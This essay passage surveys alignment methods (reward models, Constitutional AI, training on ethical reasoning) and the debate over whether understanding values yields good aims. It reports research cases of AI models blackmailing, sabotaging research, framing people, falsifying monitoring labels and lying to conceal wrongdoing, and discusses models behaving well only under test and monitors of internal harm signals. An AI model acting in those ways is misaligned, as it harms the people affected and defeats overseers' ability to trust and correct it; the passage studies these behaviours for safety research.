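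The reward model commonly turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into a prediction with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone asks how many painkillers they can safely take. Answer A gives the right dose and scores 0.5, while answer B gives a dangerous one and scores 0.3. The formula predicts that annotators will choose A 55% of the time. If an annotator chooses A, the training error is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, and the program widens the gap between the scores. With a gap of 3, the prediction would be 95% and the error 0.05.

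Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The reward model therefore learns to rank answers, but not the point at which an answer becomes harmful. If both answers recommended a dangerous dose, the annotator could say only which was less bad. Developers also usually penalise the language model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model can give high scores to strange answers unlike any that people have compared.

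OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay on what such training has achieved, cites the main result, that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size is unlikely to have contained more knowledge about the world, so the training must mainly have changed how the model used that knowledge.

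The method therefore assumes that the model already understands most of what makes one answer better than another. A few thousand choices between answers about painkillers could not teach it what an overdose does to the liver. The method also assumes that annotators can recognise harm in the answers they compare, and that they choose for the right reasons. An annotator who doesn't know the safe dose may prefer the friendlier answer, and the woman who stays in with her chatbot may prefer replies that keep her at home. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that developers tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute this view and the idea that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible.

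### Training on written principles

In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements with written principles. The model does most of the work itself:

1. It answers a request that could lead to harm.
2. Developers show it a principle, such as one against helping people to injure others, and it criticises its answer in the light of that principle.
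3. It rewrites the answer, and developers train it on the new version.
4. It compares further pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model.
5. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

The paper's summary, which *Alignment is proven tractable* also quotes, describes training a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This is an exception to the idea that a machine must learn about harm from labelled examples, as it learns about cats. The method works only because the model has already learned what "harmful" means from text that people wrote. If the model's concept of harm is too narrow, its criticisms will miss some harms. An agent whose concept covered only sudden injuries would approve the care home's rota even after checking it against a principle forbidding harm.

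Anthropic's principles have since grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions and explains the reasons for them. *Claude's Constitution* also warns that training on narrow rules may generalise badly. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

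The constitution doesn't define harm, but it mentions physical, psychological, financial and societal harms and lists factors that should affect how much weight they get. These include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Another factor is counterfactual impact, which is small if the information someone asks for is freely available. On its own, this factor would excuse a killer who shoots a man moments before somebody else would have. The list avoids this by also including whether the model would cause the harm directly.

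A model needs a good deal of understanding to follow such guidance. In one of the document's examples, which resembles the case of the two sisters, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. The constitution advises against simply claiming that nothing could have been done, and says Claude could instead point out that hindsight makes things clear that were not clear at the time. To apply this advice to the younger sister, a model would still have to suspect that she was hiding something. Askell and colleagues also write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which would apply to the robot that refuses to bring a grandmother her pills.

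### Teaching the reasons for an action

Anthropic trained Claude 4 against harmful behaviour almost entirely on ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools to act with. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the model resorted to blackmail when it worked as an agent. The same gap between conversation and agentic work affected Anthropic's reward model. When the researchers used its scores to select examples of good behaviour by agents, training on those examples worked less well than training on ones chosen by a language model told to look for the misconduct.

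They then compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model behaved badly, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training data | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which an AI agent behaves well | 15% |
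| About the same amount, with answers that also discuss the ethics of the choice | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such answers | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The first kind of data helped little, even though it consisted entirely of correct behaviour in situations very like the tests. The advice data worked far better, although the AI in it never faced a dilemma or took an action. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

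Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than demonstrating the action alone. This is plausible, but the answers that discussed ethics may have differed from the others in more than their reasoning, for example by showing more deference or candour. To obtain them, the researchers told the model, among other things, to be honest and to defer to people's decisions, and then removed these instructions before training.

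Training on dilemmas that resemble a test also makes the test a worse measure of how a model behaves in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

The researchers also changed what the model expects of AI systems. They suspect that Claude 4 read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses the term "misaligned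 personas" for characters with bad aims that a model takes on, and describes them as the main problem of its kind that developers have had to deal with in practice.

One result suggests a model can learn the principles without fully adopting them. After this training, models gave answers closer to the constitution when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in situations nobody has tried.

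Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from 2026 in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers. Such conduct alone is not enough to establish whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead.

### Whether understanding values makes alignment easier

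Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. Many early warnings about it involved machines that follow instructions too literally. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines someone who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building. The mother is thrown out of the building, which fulfils the wish because it didn't specify that she should survive unhurt.

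Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models are evidence against part of these warnings. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked. Barnett accepts that they never expected a highly intelligent machine to lack an understanding of human values. But he argues that they described two hard problems: specifying what people value in a form that a machine could use, and making the machine pursue it.

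Barnett writes that GPT-4 has come close to solving the first of these problems, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad and its answers are about as reliable as an ordinary person's. This matters because a system could understand values but might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked. Barnett points to a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at such tasks. A year later, he restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what their users mean.

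Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because the machine's goals would have to include all of it. Reliably giving a machine even a simple goal is an unsolved problem, and a complicated goal is harder still. He regards a model's ability to answer moral questions as progress on prediction, which he thinks was always the easier part. He would also rather give a powerful machine a goal such as having little impact on the world, and he doubts that it could learn this from text about ordinary human values.

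Bensinger asked how, specifically, better language understanding would make a superintelligence safer. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. A short program could do that, but it wouldn't make a powerful machine care about the answer. A commenter on Barnett's side objected that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of the decision and is slower than the machine, while a language model can be part of the machine that decides. This is a fair objection, and Constitutional AI partly supports it, since the model is trained on judgements it makes using its own understanding of harm. But the objection doesn't settle whether the training instils the intended goal.

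Another reason to expect understanding to come more easily than good aims is that failed predictions expose a model's false beliefs about people, but not its bad aims. Developers can reward good conduct, but they can only reward what they observe. A model that behaves well only because it expects a test would get the same reward as one that would behave well anyway.

The two sides also disagree about what the earlier warnings said, but that matters less than what is true of current and future systems. Barnett has the better case on specification, because nobody had to write a complete definition of harm before a model could judge a wide range of cases. *Alignment is proven tractable* rightly treats this as a major change from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom could see no way to express "happiness" in computer code. Yudkowsky is right that the ability to judge cases doesn't establish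 what a model will pursue. *Alignment is proven tractable* itself calls the alignment of language models "incredibly brittle" and notes that today's models only have to stay aligned for short periods.

Understanding harm could still make an AI more likely to have good aims. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current models learn concepts such as harmlessness early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, had no way to aim human motives directly at spreading genes.

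Barnett's optimism would be better supported if small amounts of training about harm improved conduct in very different situations, and if the improvement lasted as models became more capable. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who sides with Yudkowsky, accepts that current models care about people's preferences but doubts that more powerful ones will. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody can trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters. Yudkowsky's view would be better supported if models' judgements kept improving but their conduct under pressure did not, or if models stopped behaving well when they believed nobody was checking.

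The results from Anthropic partly support both sides. The blackmail shows that a model's understanding need not control its actions. But 3 million tokens of advice had a large effect on behaviour in situations quite unlike the advice, which would be surprising if developers could not use a model's understanding to help shape its aims. These results come from models that people can still test and retrain, whereas Yudkowsky's warning is mainly about machines too powerful for that.

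### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Researchers can also look for the link between judgement and action inside a model. As the model processes a request, its artificial neurons produce patterns of activity, some of which correlate with particular concepts. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a pattern that appears when a request is harmful could represent either the harm or the coming refusal. To tell these apart, researchers need cases in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

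A 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate internal patterns for harmfulness and refusal in several open models. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern led a model to treat harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern made it refuse, but mostly without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful. In models that answered harmful requests after further training, the internal signal of harmfulness had hardly changed, which suggests that they still recognised the requests as harmful but answered them anyway.

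The finding suggests that a monitor that reads the signal of harmfulness could raise an alarm even when the model complies with a harmful request. But the signal may have blind spots. It separates requests that people typically call harmful from those they don't, so it may not respond to a cheap staff rota or to months of evenings spent with a chatbot, even if they cause harm.

### Training a model to break norms

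*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when training data favour breaking norms. The researchers took 2,894 examples about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, the collection of everyday rules that also helped to train Delphi. A language model expanded each example into a longer scenario and wrote an opposite version that favoured breaking the rule. The researchers then trained two variants of each of three open models, one on the original rules and one on the opposites.

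AI judges checked whether the model's answer to each of 1,819 new scenarios agreed with the original norm, and whether its stated rule matched its chosen action. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.2-11B.

| Version of the model | Agreed with the norm | Violated the norm or took no clear side, with rule and action matching |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 91.5% | 8.3% |
| Trained to follow norms | 83.1% | 7.4% |
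| Trained to break norms | 36.4% | 63.4% |

The researchers also wrote 100 dilemmas in which an AI assistant must either reveal or conceal something. In one, executives have interfered in a decision to favour somebody. The original model chose to reveal this for the sake of fairness. The norm-breaking version chose to say that an investigation had found no problems, because the truth could damage the company's reputation. It often used the language of good conduct, such as setting clear boundaries, to justify concealment.

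Two of the researchers classified the reasons in a sample of 180 answers, 20 from each of nine combinations of model and instructions, without knowing which version had produced them. Self-interest was the main reason in 85% of the norm-breaking LLaMA's answers, while 40% of the original model's answers cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. Each of these percentages is based on only 20 answers. Pixtral-12B shifted in the same direction but often wrote incoherent answers, and Qwen-3.5-9B still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time.

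Instructions affected the models' answers as much as training did. When the developers' standing instructions stressed honesty and fairness, every version of LLaMA gave moral reasons in all the sampled answers, including the version trained to break norms. Instructions with the opposite emphasis made even the original model's answers mostly self-interested. The additional training had changed the model's default behaviour without removing its ability to reason morally.

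Nguyen and colleagues' figures give limited support to their claim that a model's stated recognition of a moral rule doesn't predict whether it will follow the rule. When the norm-breaking LLaMA went against the original norm, the rule it stated almost always matched its action, so it seems to have adopted a different rule rather than ignored the one it stated. This is uncertain, because the two AI judges agreed only weakly about whether rules and actions matched (a kappa of 0.25).

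The study is also inconsistent about which choice is harmful. When describing the dilemmas, it treats keeping a secret as the safe option and revealing it as potentially harmful, but in its results it counts concealment as the misconduct. Lying about an investigation is plainly bad, but telling someone's partner about a hidden addiction could hurt both of them. The scores therefore measure a change in attitude to fairness and honesty better than a change in the amount of harm.

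The norm-breaking examples differed from the others in style as well as content, since one AI model wrote them all and they were 2.3 times as long. The three models are also small by current standards. A follow-up could show the model trained on norm-breaking examples the same lie told by a human employee and ask whether the lie wrongs anybody. If the model still answered yes, the training would have changed what it does more than what it can recognise.
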